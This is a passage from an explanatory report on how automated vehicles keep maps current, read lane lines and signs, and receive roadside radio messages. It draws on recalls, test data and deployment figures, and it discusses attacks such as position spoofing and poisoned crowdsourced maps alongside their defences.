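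However, Lambert and Hays concentrated on permanent changes, and they write that temporary ones are far more frequent in cities. Including cones and held signs would therefore raise the Pittsburgh rate above 0.0015, though their data don't show by how much. They also estimated that a car has about a 5.5 in 100,000 chance, at any given moment, of being in a square that has changed since its map was made. At 33 squares per kilometre, a car would meet one such square about every 540 km, or on roughly one 10 km trip in 54. The true share of trips is probably lower, because one repainted lane can run through many squares.

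### The cost of keeping up

Dedicated survey vehicles are expensive, so mapping companies also pay for data from ordinary vehicles, a practice called crowdsourcing. *Efficient and Cost-effective Vehicle Recruitment for HD Map Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of HERE, a mapping company whose crowdsourced map became part of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale, in 2021. Buses and taxis have supplied data too, but *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) lists noise, sparse sampling and uneven sensor quality among the obstacles. *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map* (2026) says that temporary information needs to be updated within minutes or even seconds. A street that two contributing vehicles use each day cannot be updated that often.

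The latter paper defines the company's problem as minimising the sum of two costs, the profit it loses from an outdated map and the money it pays for data. In a simplified version, a survey costs c per kilometre and each outstanding change costs h per day:

daily cost per km = c/T + h × r × T/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c / (h × r)). On a street where changes are four times as frequent, the best interval is half as long. That street would still have twice as many outstanding changes on average, because changes arrive four times as fast and wait half as long to be mapped. A company that minimised its costs in this way would therefore have the least accurate map where the roads change the most. Assigning a higher cost, h, to a stale entry would shorten the interval further.

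### Detecting that the road has changed

A car doesn't have to wait for a map update if it can detect that the map is wrong. Lambert and Hays built the first public test of this ability that uses real road changes. It contains 1,043 recordings from driverless cars, more than 200 of which include a change to lanes or crosswalks. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they trained their models on accurate maps they had altered, for example by deleting a crosswalk or changing the colour of a lane line.

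The best main model compared the front camera image with a rendering of the map from the same viewpoint. It averaged 84% accuracy on synthetic changes and 72% on real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used a view from above scored up to 92% on synthetic changes but only 66% to 67% on real ones. A developer who tested only on synthetic changes would have chosen a design that performed worse on real ones and greatly overestimated its accuracy.

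The model detected 67% of real changes and correctly passed 78% of unchanged places, which average to 72%. The rate for unchanged places matters more because changes are rare. At the frequency Lambert and Hays measured, about 55 in a million squares would have changed. The model would flag 37 of these and about 220,000 unchanged squares, so only about one alarm in 6,000 would be real. A working system could do better by requiring several frames or cars to agree, but worn paint or a confusing junction would mislead each car in much the same way. Lambert and Hays write that such a model is still far from accurate enough for use in a vehicle.

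RTMap, a 2025 system, was tested on the same recordings. Du and colleagues report that it detected 49% of changes and correctly passed 66% of unchanged scenes, compared with 40% and 68% for the earlier method in their own version of the test. RTMap missed about half of the changes, although they describe it as highly sensitive to them. The earlier method's results differ between the two papers, which suggests that the test conditions were not the same, so RTMap's 49% cannot be compared directly with Lambert and Hays's 67%.

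Neither system is meant to detect the cues that cause robotaxis the most trouble. Lambert and Hays propose leaving cones, barriers and temporary lanes to the car's ordinary object detection. In RTMap, the shared map combines observations from many trips, and Du and colleagues write that this process gradually removes temporary features. That is reasonable for a map of permanent structure, which should not include a lorry that was parked there last week. But a process that favours repeated observations cannot easily distinguish a one-night lane closure from an error.

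### The pole that had no edge

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. According to The Robot Report, the car was travelling at 8 mph, the alley's poles stood at road level with no kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed, lists four conditions that all had to be true for a collision:

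- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The need for all four conditions gives less protection than it appears to, because they are likely to occur together. In an alley without kerbs, poles stand within the road, an accurate edge is hard to define, and a car may pull over with nothing else nearby. The missing edge and the low score would each have been less serious if the other safeguard had worked.

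Nothing in the report suggests that the pole was new, so the map was not stale in the sense of the formula, and hourly updates would have repeated the omission. Waymo revised the map to put a hard edge between such poles and the drivable surface, and it changed how the software responds to poles. All the affected cars had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

### A map used to keep cars away from water

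Two years later Waymo used its map as part of an emergency remedy. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed, but kept going. The flood swept it away, and Waymo suspended service in the city, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports.

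The car had detected the hazard, so a better map of standing water would have added little. Its mistake was to slow instead of stopping. Waymo could restrict where its cars drove sooner than it could develop and test a change to that decision. On the same day, it used weather-related controls and changes to the vehicles' maps to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The restrictions covered all 3,791 vehicles. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA recorded that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

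A map used in this way records where driving is judged too risky in certain conditions, such as a particular underpass in heavy rain. The record stays valid after the water drains because the forecast switches the restriction on and off. However, somebody must first identify the underpass, and the restriction also closes roads that are dry. It does not change how the software behaves on flooded roads outside the excluded areas. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that additional software safeguards were on the way (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

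The opposite error appeared within weeks. FOX 7 Austin describes a video from early May of a Waymo car blocking an Austin street, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. No map can show how deep a puddle is, so in such cases the car has to rely on its sensors and its rule for stopping.

### Speed limits in ordinary cars

Drivers of ordinary cars in Europe face similar problems with speed limits. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the current limit and alerts a driver who exceeds it. These systems can read signs with a camera, look up the limit in a stored map, or do both.

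A camera's typical mistake is to pick up a speed limit that does not apply to the car. It may read a limit from a slip road beside the motorway, or read a sign correctly but miss the small plate below that restricts it to lorries. Advertisements can also cause errors, as Nassi and colleagues' lottery poster did. A map that ties each limit to a lane avoids these mistakes, but it can contain a limit that the authorities have since changed.

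The staleness formula gives the length of that error. If a city cuts a street's limit from 50 to 30 km/h and the manufacturer updates its maps every 90 days, the map keeps the old limit for 45 days on average, plus any delay in delivery. If the car's owner never installs the updates, the old limit stays indefinitely. Temporary limits at roadworks are a worse problem because they may begin and end between two updates. Only the camera can then be right, and a system that favours its map would display the higher, permanent limit where workers are present.

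### Driving without a stored map

Some developers reject detailed stored maps. Tesla is the best known of them, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that a car that depends on precise maps fails when the road no longer matches them. People can drive on unfamiliar roads with only simple directions, the argument goes, so a capable car should be able to as well. A car without such maps can also drive in a new city before anyone has surveyed it. Lambert and Hays, who worked on their study at the driverless-car company Argo AI, report that the difficulty of detecting changes had led several researchers to reject such maps too.

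In online mapping, the car builds a local map as it drives. The map cannot be stale, because T is in effect zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have spared companies costly surveys and solved the problem of outdated maps. But they associate a first drive through an unmapped area with basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking, and they associate Level 4 driving with a map built from many earlier trips.

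Supporters of stored maps argue that they provide information sensors cannot detect. Lambert and Hays point out that a map built during the drive cannot include anything hidden from view, such as a lane line under a queue of traffic. A stored map also holds local driving rules and extends past the next bend. Supporters accept that roads change, and propose constantly checking the map against sensor data.

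The 2025 RTMap paper gives some idea of how much data from earlier trips can improve map accuracy. It tested how well several systems reproduced lane dividers, road boundaries and crosswalks at 15 places that cars had passed several times. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a system finds more of the real elements and invents fewer. Three recent online methods scored 37% to 40% on straight roads and 26% to 28% on turns. Using data from earlier trips, RTMap scored 58% on straight roads and 55% on turns by the third pass.

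That gain is large, particularly on turns at junctions, where lane layout matters most. But the test somewhat favoured stored maps, because Du and colleagues deliberately added errors to the cars' positions, which lowered the online methods' scores. The test also covered only fifteen places, and the makers of one system ran it. A score for drawing lane lines also doesn't measure how well a car drives, since a planner may still work when a crosswalk is drawn slightly out of place.

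The two approaches have been converging. In their 2026 survey of road perception, Zhao and colleagues describe high-definition maps as shifting from fixed records towards online updating and change detection. RTMap builds a map on the first pass and improves it on later ones.

The dispute lacks a comparison of the same car on the same roads with and without its map. Waymo's fleet has a low crash rate, but it relies on lidar, careful choice of roads and much else besides maps, so the rate doesn't show how much the maps contribute. Waymo's recalls support Musk's point that a changed road is hard for a mapped car. They don't show that removing the map would help, because a car without one would still have to recognise the cones. It would also have less evidence that a stop sign on a billboard isn't a real sign.

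### False positions and false maps

An attacker can exploit a map by moving the car within it, by altering the map, or by deceiving the vehicles that build it.

To move the car, the attacker transmits fake satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Matching against the map limits the effect, because a system such as RTMap uses the satellite position only to choose the right piece of map and a starting point. Du and colleagues tested mapping with typical starting errors of 0.75 m sideways and 1.5 m lengthwise. A false position one lane to the side is off by 3.5 m, nearly five times the typical sideways error, so the tests provide little evidence about how the matching would respond.

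A position error of exactly one lane is also especially hard to detect, because lane lines repeat. If a car on a wide road starts with an estimated position one lane too far to the left, most of the lines it detects will still match lines in the map, and only the edges of the road will not. The car might then look up the arrows and signals for the wrong lane and proceed on a green light meant for others, even though its cameras read everything correctly. Wheel and motion sensors offer some protection, since a car cannot jump 3.5 m sideways in an instant, but they are less useful against a false position that drifts slowly.

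A corrupted map update would affect far more cars. Waymo restricted 3,791 vehicles in a single day after the San Antonio flood, and a tampered file or an engineer's mistake could spread through a fleet just as quickly. Comparing the maps in several cars would not reveal the error, because they are all copies. A digital signature can show that the file came from the operator, but it would not detect an edge missing from the operator's own map.

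In a crowdsourced map, an attacker could instead submit false observations. RTMap combines reports of the same point, giving more weight to those with lower stated uncertainty. This method is sound if the cars are honest. But suppose nine honest cars report the position of a lane line with an uncertainty of 0.3 m, and a tenth car reports it 2 m away with a claimed uncertainty of 0.05 m. The weight of a report is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Each honest report therefore has a weight of about 11, for a total of 100, while the false report has a weight of 400. Ignoring the weight of the existing map, the line would move by 80% of 2 m, or 1.6 m. An operator could prevent this by capping the confidence that any one car can claim, or by using reports only from cars it controls.

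Neither measure helps when cars accurately report false markings. A projector can cast false lane lines on the road, as researchers have done on a test track, and every passing car would then report the same lines. Voting corrects errors that differ from car to car, so it would not catch this one. An existing map offers some defence, because the false lines would conflict with it and the operator could send someone to check. A car that builds its map as it drives has no earlier map to compare them with, and could steer by the false lines immediately.

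## Markings and signs made for machines

Painted lines and signs are up to date as soon as a crew changes them, unlike a stored map, but they hold far less information than a map does. The simplest aid of this kind is a better lane line, which shows only where the edge of a lane is. The most informative is a coded sign, which could give a rule, the lane it applies to and the sign's position.

### Wider and brighter lane lines

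A lane line marks the edge of a lane, and its pattern shows whether a car may cross it. A camera finds the line by its contrast with the road surface. Lidar can find it too, because the paint contains glass beads that reflect the laser strongly, as *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) explains.

Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured how much contrast survives rain and glare. They used the formula

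contrast = (L − R) / (L + R)

where L is the brightness of the line in the camera image and R is the brightness of the road beside it. A contrast of 0 means that the two are equally bright, and the maximum is 1. On a test track in Austria, a car with an open-source driver-assistance program drove along two types of line, flat ones and structured ones, whose raised texture lets water drain away.

| Conditions | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection, flat | Detection, structured |
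| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 0.66 | 87% | 84% |
| Dusk, dry, glare | 0.24 | 0.18 | 81% | 77% |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 0.09 | 71% | 81% |
| Night, wet road, glare | 0.02 | 0.08 | 56% | 87% |
| Dusk, rain, glare | 0.03 | 0.02 | 53% | 39% |

Water reduced the contrast of both flat and structured lines below 0.1. Structured lines usually kept more contrast, and the software detected them more often, except in combined rain and glare, when neither type worked well. On dry roads, flat lines did slightly better.

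Contrast only partly predicted whether the software would detect a line. Across the five conditions, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones, and with five data points the second figure could easily be chance. Certad and colleagues could not find a minimum contrast above which the software worked, so a road agency can't just rely on a contrast limit. They tested one program, at 30 km/h or less. Two of the four researchers worked for a company that makes road-marking materials, and the paper recommends making structured lines compulsory.

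The evidence for wider lines is weaker. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, compared 4-inch (10 cm) and 6-inch (15 cm) lines for Minnesota's transportation department. On a closed course, a camera system detected the wider lines about as well as the narrower ones at night and less well by day, which the researchers had not expected. On open roads near Minneapolis, a Mobileye camera detected both widths at similar distances. Repainting an old 4-inch line improved detection substantially, so upkeep seems to matter more than width.

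The main argument for wide lines is that they should stay detectable for longer as they wear. Pike and colleagues could not check this because they had no worn 6-inch lines to test. They still recommended 6-inch lines, but acknowledged that their results on width were inconclusive.

The cameras also did better when dashes took up more of a broken line. Drivers liked this too. MnDOT's *Examining Driver Preferences for Lane Line Patterns and Widths* (2025) reports that 56 people drove through 11 stretches of road and most preferred 6-inch lines with 12.5-foot dashes and 37.5-foot gaps. Minnesota made this pattern its standard for new and repainted roads from 2026. The old standard was a 4-inch line with 10-foot dashes and 40-foot gaps, so each 50 feet of broken line now needs about 88% more paint:

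(6 × 12.5) / (4 × 10) = 1.875

On pale concrete, the state will also paint a black stripe after each white dash. In tests by Pike and colleagues, cameras detected this pattern better than plain white lines.

To help cameras detect lane markings, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which publishes the US manual on signs and markings, proposed requiring 6-inch-wide lines on freeways and on other roads with speed limits above 40 mph. It dropped the requirement in December 2023 after agencies objected to the cost. According to Pike and colleagues, some agencies had warned that they might stop painting lines on roads where lines are optional.

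Better paint can also make a car more likely to follow a line that does not apply to it. Pike and colleagues drove four 2022 car models through 37 test areas, and most of the unwanted manoeuvres happened at ramps and turning bays, where cars drifted towards the opening or drove into it. Dotted lines across exit ramps reduced the drift. At large junctions, however, some cars going straight on reacted to genuine, legible dotted lines meant for turning traffic and tried to follow them.

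### Wires and magnets in the road

A buried wire carrying an alternating current produces a magnetic field, which coils under a car can use to measure the car's distance from the wire. Magnets set in the road do the same job without a power supply. They can also carry a short code if some have their north pole facing up and others their south. At one magnet per metre, an eight-bit code would take up 8 m of road.

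Rain, snow and dirt barely affect either system, and traffic can't rub the equipment off. But a wire stops working if the power fails, and road crews can damage wires or magnets when they dig up or resurface the road. The road owner has to maintain equipment that nobody can see and that is hard to move. If a crew closes a lane with cones, the wire still marks that lane, and a car that followed the wire instead of the cones would drive into the roadworks.

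A wire can guide a car along its path, but the car must rely on its sensors to detect objects in the way, as an accident in Eiheiji, central Japan, shows. In May 2023 the town started a Level 4 service with a small vehicle that AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* compares to an electric golf cart. On 29 October it hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the town government attributed the accident to a failure to recognise the object visually. The vehicle detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and none of the four passengers was hurt.

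A vehicle travelling at 4 km/h needs about 1.2 m to stop on dry asphalt, including a one-second reaction time, according to the stopping formula in Vassilev and colleagues' study. The Eiheiji vehicle would therefore have had ample time to stop if it had recognised the bicycle. More accurate guidance would not have helped it do so. The town suspended the service and planned to improve the vehicle's visual recognition. IATSS, a Japanese traffic-safety research association, also asks whether the powers and duties of the person monitoring the vehicle remotely were clear.

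### Signs of uniform design

The shape and colour of a standardised sign indicate its type. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US national manual, reserves the octagon for stop signs and the sideways pennant for no-passing zones. Distinctive shapes help a camera at long range. Lazar and colleagues note that a sign 200 m away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, too few to read words but perhaps enough to suggest a shape.

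US signs also need a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source so that drivers can read them by headlight. The surface wears out, and agencies must have a method for keeping signs above a minimum level of retroreflectivity, according to FHWA's *Sign Retroreflectivity*. The same surface helps lidar, because it returns the laser much more strongly than most objects do. A stop sign printed on an ordinary billboard would probably return a weaker signal, which could help a car reject it. Lazar and colleagues used the reflection to find signs and did not test whether it could help reject pictures of them. It would not help a car reject a genuine sign on the back of a lorry.

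The 2023 manual added a part on automated vehicles, and the Wisconsin DOT's adopted version, *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, closely follows the national text. Road agencies do not have to use this part. It mostly lists measures, including 6-inch lines, that an agency "should consider" if it wants to accommodate these vehicles.

Several other measures make clear where a cue applies and for how long. They include placing each sign so that it clearly belongs to its own lane or road, especially where parallel roads have different limits, and marking the end of roadworks with a sign so that a vehicle doesn't have to infer when a temporary rule expires. Agencies should also remove old lines from long-running roadworks as soon as practical, because leftover paint and scars in the surface can put a vehicle in the wrong position. The advice has hardly changed since.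 FHWA revised the manual in March 2026, but describes the changes as technical corrections in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026).

Uniform signs help machines, but uniformity doesn't make a handwritten board at a farm gate easier to read, and an advertiser or prankster can easily copy a standard design.

### Codes for machines

A code on a sign can hold details that a vehicle would otherwise have to infer from camera images, such as the lane, hours and vehicles the sign applies to. FHWA calls bar codes, QR codes and similar patterns "scanning graphics" and generally bans them from signs that drivers can see, apart from small maintenance codes. A code on a sign that supports driving automation must be invisible to people and must not make the sign harder for them to recognise. California kept this rule in Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026).

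One way to meet the rule is to print the code in a material that shows up only in infrared light. The car then needs a camera that detects infrared and, at night, a lamp that emits it.

Reading distance is a difficulty. If a sign covers 10 pixels from side to side at 200 m, its width at a distance of d metres is roughly

width in pixels = 2,000 / d

The smallest QR code is a grid of 21 by 21 squares. If the camera needs two pixels for each square and the code fills the whole sign, the code must appear 42 pixels wide, as it does from about 48 m. A code with room for a position and a digital signature might need 37 squares a side, or 74 pixels, and be readable from about 27 m. At 30 mph, Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives a stopping distance of about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet, so the car would read the larger code barely in time to stop on a dry road and far too late on a wet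 one. A sharper camera could read the code from farther away, but the car could still detect the sign's octagonal shape long before it could read the code. A code is therefore better suited to confirming or qualifying a sign than to replacing it.

Codes also fail differently from plain signs. A muddy stop sign is still an octagon and partly red. A QR code includes spare data that lets a reader reconstruct small damaged areas, but the reader gets nothing once the damage exceeds that allowance. A maintenance crew can't see an invisible code fading, so the agency would have to inspect its signs with an infrared reader. A vandal could block the code with a coating that absorbs infrared, and the sign might still look normal to people.

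Radio tags avoid the problems of dirt and fading. A tag embedded in the road or attached to a sign transmits a number or a short message when a reader comes near. But someone can copy the message from a simple tag too, and the road owner would have to replace tags that fail.

### A genuine code in the wrong place

Suppose an agency puts digitally signed codes on its speed-limit signs. The signature prevents a stranger from inventing a message, but someone could copy the code, signature included, from a 110 km/h motorway sign and stick it on a sign beside a school. A car that checked only the signature would accept the copy, because the agency did issue that message.

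To detect the move, the car needs to know where the code belongs. Each further item in the code closes off one kind of misuse:

| What the code contains | Copy moved to another road | Copy kept after the agency withdraws the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed limit only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Limit and signature | Accepted | Accepted |
| Limit, position and signature | Rejected | Accepted |
| Limit, position, expiry date and signature | Rejected | Rejected after the date |

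The signature must cover the position and the expiry date, or someone copying the code could change them. An expiry date creates work, because the agency has to replace the code on every sign before it expires. If the agency falls behind, cars will start rejecting valid signs.

The position check depends on how accurately the car estimates its own position. A motorway and its slip road may run 10 m apart. If a car tolerates a 20 m difference, someone could move the slip road's code to the motorway and the car would accept it. Adding the road name and lane helps if the car has located itself correctly on its map. An attacker who makes the car miscalculate its position could therefore defeat both the map and the coded sign.

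Temporary signs are the hardest to protect this way, because a factory can't print the position of a paddle that a road worker carries from site to site. The crew would need an electronic sign that updates its position whenever someone sets it down, which adds batteries, software and another device to keep secure.

People can also move or steal plain signs, and a misplaced stop sign can mislead both human drivers and automated cars. But people notice and complain, and a road crew puts the sign back. A false code that only machines can read would affect every car equipped to read it, while the sign looked normal to people. By requiring invisible codes, FHWA keeps signs clear for human drivers but also removes this informal check.

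A car could restore part of the check by comparing the code with the visible face of the sign and reporting any mismatch. Until the mismatch is resolved, it could follow the stricter of the two, as it might with unverified words on a sign. A false code could then slow cars down but not raise their speed limit. However, a car could never use a code to correct a sign whose visible face was wrongly strict, for instance because a vandal had altered the number.

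## Radio messages from the roadside

A camera may have to be within 50 m of a coded sign to read it, and a lorry can block its view. Radio reaches farther and gets around many obstacles, and a transmitter can change its message in a fraction of a second. Road agencies already send radio messages over V2X, mostly from roadside units at junctions with traffic lights.

### What a roadside unit sends

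| Message | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Signal phase and timing | The current state of each light and when it is due to change |
| Junction layout | The path of every lane, the turns allowed from it and the light that governs each turn |
| Work-zone or hazard notice | The place, type and expected duration of a closure, temporary limit or danger such as ice |
| Relayed detections | The positions of people and vehicles that sensors at the junction have picked up |

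In the talk *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication*, Kenney (2026), a Toyota researcher who argues for the technology, describes how roadside units protect pedestrians. Cameras or lidar at a junction detect someone crossing, and the roadside unit warns any equipped car on a path towards that person. The pedestrian does not need a transmitter. Japan already uses this method. Equipped vehicles also broadcast their own position, speed, heading and braking, mainly to avoid collisions with one another.

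A roadside unit typically sends signal timing ten times a second and the road layout, which seldom changes, about once a second. The messages usually reach a few hundred metres, less where buildings or large vehicles block the signal. A car at 120 km/h crosses 300 m in 9 seconds, during which the unit sends about 90 timing messages. Even if interference destroyed half of them at random, the car would have only about a 4% chance of losing ten in a row and so going a full second without an update.

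Distance is a tighter constraint. A car at 120 km/h needs about 264 m to stop on wet asphalt, according to Vassilev and colleagues' formula. If the transmitter stood at the start of a closed lane, a car would receive the notice barely in time to stop, so the agency needs to place a unit before the closure.

These figures are for direct V2X, in which the car receives the signal straight from the roadside unit. In networked V2X, the message travels over the mobile phone network through a central server. This can cover a whole country without roadside units, but it is slower, and the car needs a phone signal.

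### From a broadcast to one lane

A roadside unit sends the same message to every car, so each car has to find the part that applies to it:

1. The car estimates its position and heading.
2. It compares them with the lane paths in the layout message to find its own lane.
3. It looks up which light governs its intended turn from that lane.
4. It finds that light's current state in the timing message and checks that the message is recent.

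With a camera, the software has to infer which lights belong to which lanes. With these messages, the agency that wrote the layout has already linked them, so knowing which lights apply depends mostly on whether the car has identified its lane correctly. The US Department of Transportation briefing *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) says that applications needing lane-level positions require accuracy better than 1.5 m, and that tall buildings degrade satellite positioning.

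A car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane will look up the wrong lane if its position estimate is off by more than 1.75 m sideways. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 24% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.5 m and 2% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.75 m. The car could then act on another lane's green light, as it could with a false position on a stored map. Matching against a stored map, as RTMap does, would greatly reduce such errors, so a message is most useful to a car that already locates itself well.

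Like a map, the layout message can mislead every car at once if an engineer links a lane to the wrong light or nobody updates the file after a crew repaints the junction. The file is cheap to prepare, at $220 per junction for one project in Washington State according to USDOT, but the agency has to remember to revise it.

Kenney points out that V2X standards generally specify what a sender transmits but not how the receiver responds. Two manufacturers' cars could therefore receive the same closure notice, and one could change lanes while the other displays a warning. The standards don't specify which information should take precedence or how long the car should act on a message.

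### Failures that a message could prevent

If a lorry hides a traffic light, a car's camera may miss the signal, but the timing message still arrives. The message also includes when the light is due to change, which a camera cannot read from the light itself. It could also help when low sun or a failed lamp makes the light hard for the camera to read. However, the car loses this protection if someone jams the message, and gets a false instruction if someone forges it.

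A closure that began an hour ago is probably too recent for the stored map. A radio notice can prompt the car to change lanes or choose another route before its cameras detect a cone. Such a notice might have helped the six Waymo cars that missed the ramp closure signs in Phoenix, because the roadwork was planned and the road agency could have listed it in advance.

The benefit is less certain for the later Bay Area entries. Waymo gave two causes, one of which was that a car had recognised the closure but given something else higher priority. A radio notice would do little in that case.

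Roadside radio messages leave out some instructions. When an officer directs traffic by hand while the lights keep running, a roadside unit continues to broadcast the state of the lights. In the May 2026 crash, cross-traffic hid an officer from a Waymo car that he had stopped. A message showing a green light would have made that car's mistake more likely, unless the software gave the officer priority over the broadcast and kept track of him while he was hidden. A handwritten board at a farm gate also has no radio, and neither does a worker's paddle unless someone builds one in.

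### The loss of spectrum in 2020

Two kinds of radio compete to carry direct V2X. Europe and Japan use one adapted from Wi-Fi, while China and the United States use one adapted from mobile phone technology. The phone-derived kind has 4G and 5G versions, which Kenney writes can neither work together nor coexist. Most of the world has set aside frequencies near 5.9 GHz for V2X, with 70 MHz in Europe, 30 MHz in North America and 20 MHz in China.

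According to Kenney, the United States had 75 MHz of spectrum for V2X and completed a successful large field trial in 2012. The next year, the Wi-Fi industry asked for most of the band. In 2014, NHTSA decided to pursue a rule requiring cars to carry the Wi-Fi type of radio, and General Motors announced plans to install V2X from 2017. The rule was abandoned in 2017, but GM went ahead with its plans that year. Toyota announced its own plan in 2018 and paused it a year later, citing regulatory uncertainty and disagreement among manufacturers.

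In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates US radio frequencies, gave 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and left 30 MHz for V2X. It also decided to move V2X to the phone-derived radio, and made the change final in 2024. A manufacturer that had fitted the Wi-Fi-based V2X radio early had therefore chosen a standard that the regulator later abandoned.

The loss of spectrum limits which messages agencies and vehicles can send. Signal timing messages are short, while relayed detections are longer because each one describes many objects. Thirty megahertz is enough to start with, but at a busy city junction it may eventually be too little for both.

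### Deployment in 2026

Kenney's figures from May 2026 show large differences between regions:

| Region | Vehicles with direct V2X | Radio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | More than 2.5 million | Adapted from Wi-Fi |
| Japan | More than 700,000 | Adapted from Wi-Fi, at 760 MHz |
| China | About 100,000 in active use | Adapted from mobile phones |
| United States | Very few | Adapted from mobile phones |

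Europe also has about 10,000 roadside units. The United States has thousands, and 31 states had some direct V2X by March 2026, but hardly any cars can receive the messages.

According to Kenney's summary, the US plan of August 2024 aimed to equip 20% of intersections by 2028, 47% by 2031 and 75% by 2036. It also called for two carmakers to take part by 2028 and six by 2036. The country has roughly 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. If the target covers all of them, 20% is about 60,000, and the thousands of units in early 2026 fall far short of that. USDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026) nevertheless describes widespread V2X deployment as the current focus of the department's intelligent-transport office.

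China has missed its targets by a wider margin. A 2020 roadmap from the China Society of Automotive Engineers aimed to have V2X radios in half of new cars by 2025. Chinese buyers take more than 20 million new cars a year, so that would mean more than 10 million cars with radios annually. Kenney's figure of 100,000 covers only active vehicles, but no plausible adjustment would raise it to the target.

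The European Union never set a comparable target for vehicles. In 2019 the member states rejected a proposal that would have favoured the Wi-Fi type of radio, and the rules have stayed neutral between technologies. Europe's 2.5 million equipped vehicles are about 1% of the cars in the EU. The EU has stronger requirements for data, and each member state must run a national access point where road operators publish traffic information.

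These low shares explain much of the slow progress. If a share v of vehicles and a share u of junctions have radios, then

chance that two cars meeting can exchange messages = v²

chance that a car at a junction gets a message = v × u

If 1% of vehicles are equipped, two cars can exchange messages in only 1 of every 10,000 encounters. Early buyers gain almost nothing, because the benefit depends on what other buyers do. Kenney lists this among the main obstacles and thinks most regions now leave the decision to each manufacturer. A robotaxi operator, though, can equip its whole fleet, so v can be 1 from the first day and its benefit then depends only on u.

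### Spain's connected cones

*Tráfico intensifica la vigilancia sobre los tramos de carreteras en obras* (2026), a press release from Spain's national traffic authority, the DGT, reports that the DGT has certified its first two models of connected cone for temporary roadworks. Spain had 154 crashes related to road maintenance in 2025, and 26 of them involved workers on foot.

When a crew sets the cone down and switches it on, it sends its position to a DGT platform, which opens an incident at the national traffic centre and passes the data to message signs, navigation services and connected cars. Another message closes the incident when the crew finishes. Passing cars do not receive the cone's signal directly, so drivers get the warning only if their app or car displays the DGT's data.

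Two test laboratories checked the cones against a DGT resolution of 17 January 2025, as LCOE's *Certificado de cumplimiento* (2026) and IDIADA's *Certificado de cumplimiento* (2026) record. The Spanish news site OKDIARIO gives its time limits, which translate into distances as follows:

| Requirement | Limit | Distance at 120 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The switch-on message reaches the platform | 120 seconds | 4 km |
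| Age of a message when it arrives | 30 seconds | 1 km |
| Gap between later messages | 5 minutes | 10 km |

A car less than 4 km away when the crew switches on the cone could therefore reach the works before the platform records them. On a road carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour in that direction, about 50 would pass in those two minutes. The navigation service then adds further delay.

The five-minute gap matters most when the works move. A crew mowing a verge at 5 km/h covers about 400 m between messages. The DGT's *Resolución de 30 de noviembre de 2021* (2021) set a 100-second interval for the V-16, a flashing beacon that drivers put on the roof of a broken-down car. Spain made the connected version compulsory on 1 January 2026 (DGT, 2025). The shorter interval makes sense for the beacon because breakdowns are sudden and usually short. A cone may stay out all night, and transmitting less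 often probably saves power.

The position is too coarse to identify a lane. DGT's *Resolución de 21 de octubre de 2022* (2022), the earlier version of the rules, allowed an error of 5 m, which is more than the width of a lane. The message format had fields for an identifier, the time, the position and the quality of the satellite fix, but none for the lane. A car that receives the message can slow down, prepare to merge or take another road, but it still needs its cameras to find out which lane is shut.

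In the United States, many state agencies publish roadworks in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which can include the status of each lane. These feeds often rely on planned schedules, and rain can cancel a closure or make it overrun. A cone is better evidence that a crew has started, but a good schedule identifies the lane and gives much more warning. An agency could list the planned closure and use the cone to confirm when it begins and ends.

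### A cone left on, and a closure nobody reported

If a crew reopens a lane and loads the cones into its lorry without switching one off, that cone keeps transmitting. The closure stays listed and may appear to move down the motorway with the lorry. The 2022 message format fixed the speed field at zero, so a message from a cone in a moving lorry would look like one from a cone on the road. The platform could detect the movement by comparing successive positions, but this would not reveal a cone left switched on at the roadside.

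A car that ignored notices wherever it detected no workers would ignore some valid closures. OKDIARIO gives the example of a lane that stays closed overnight after the crew has gone home.

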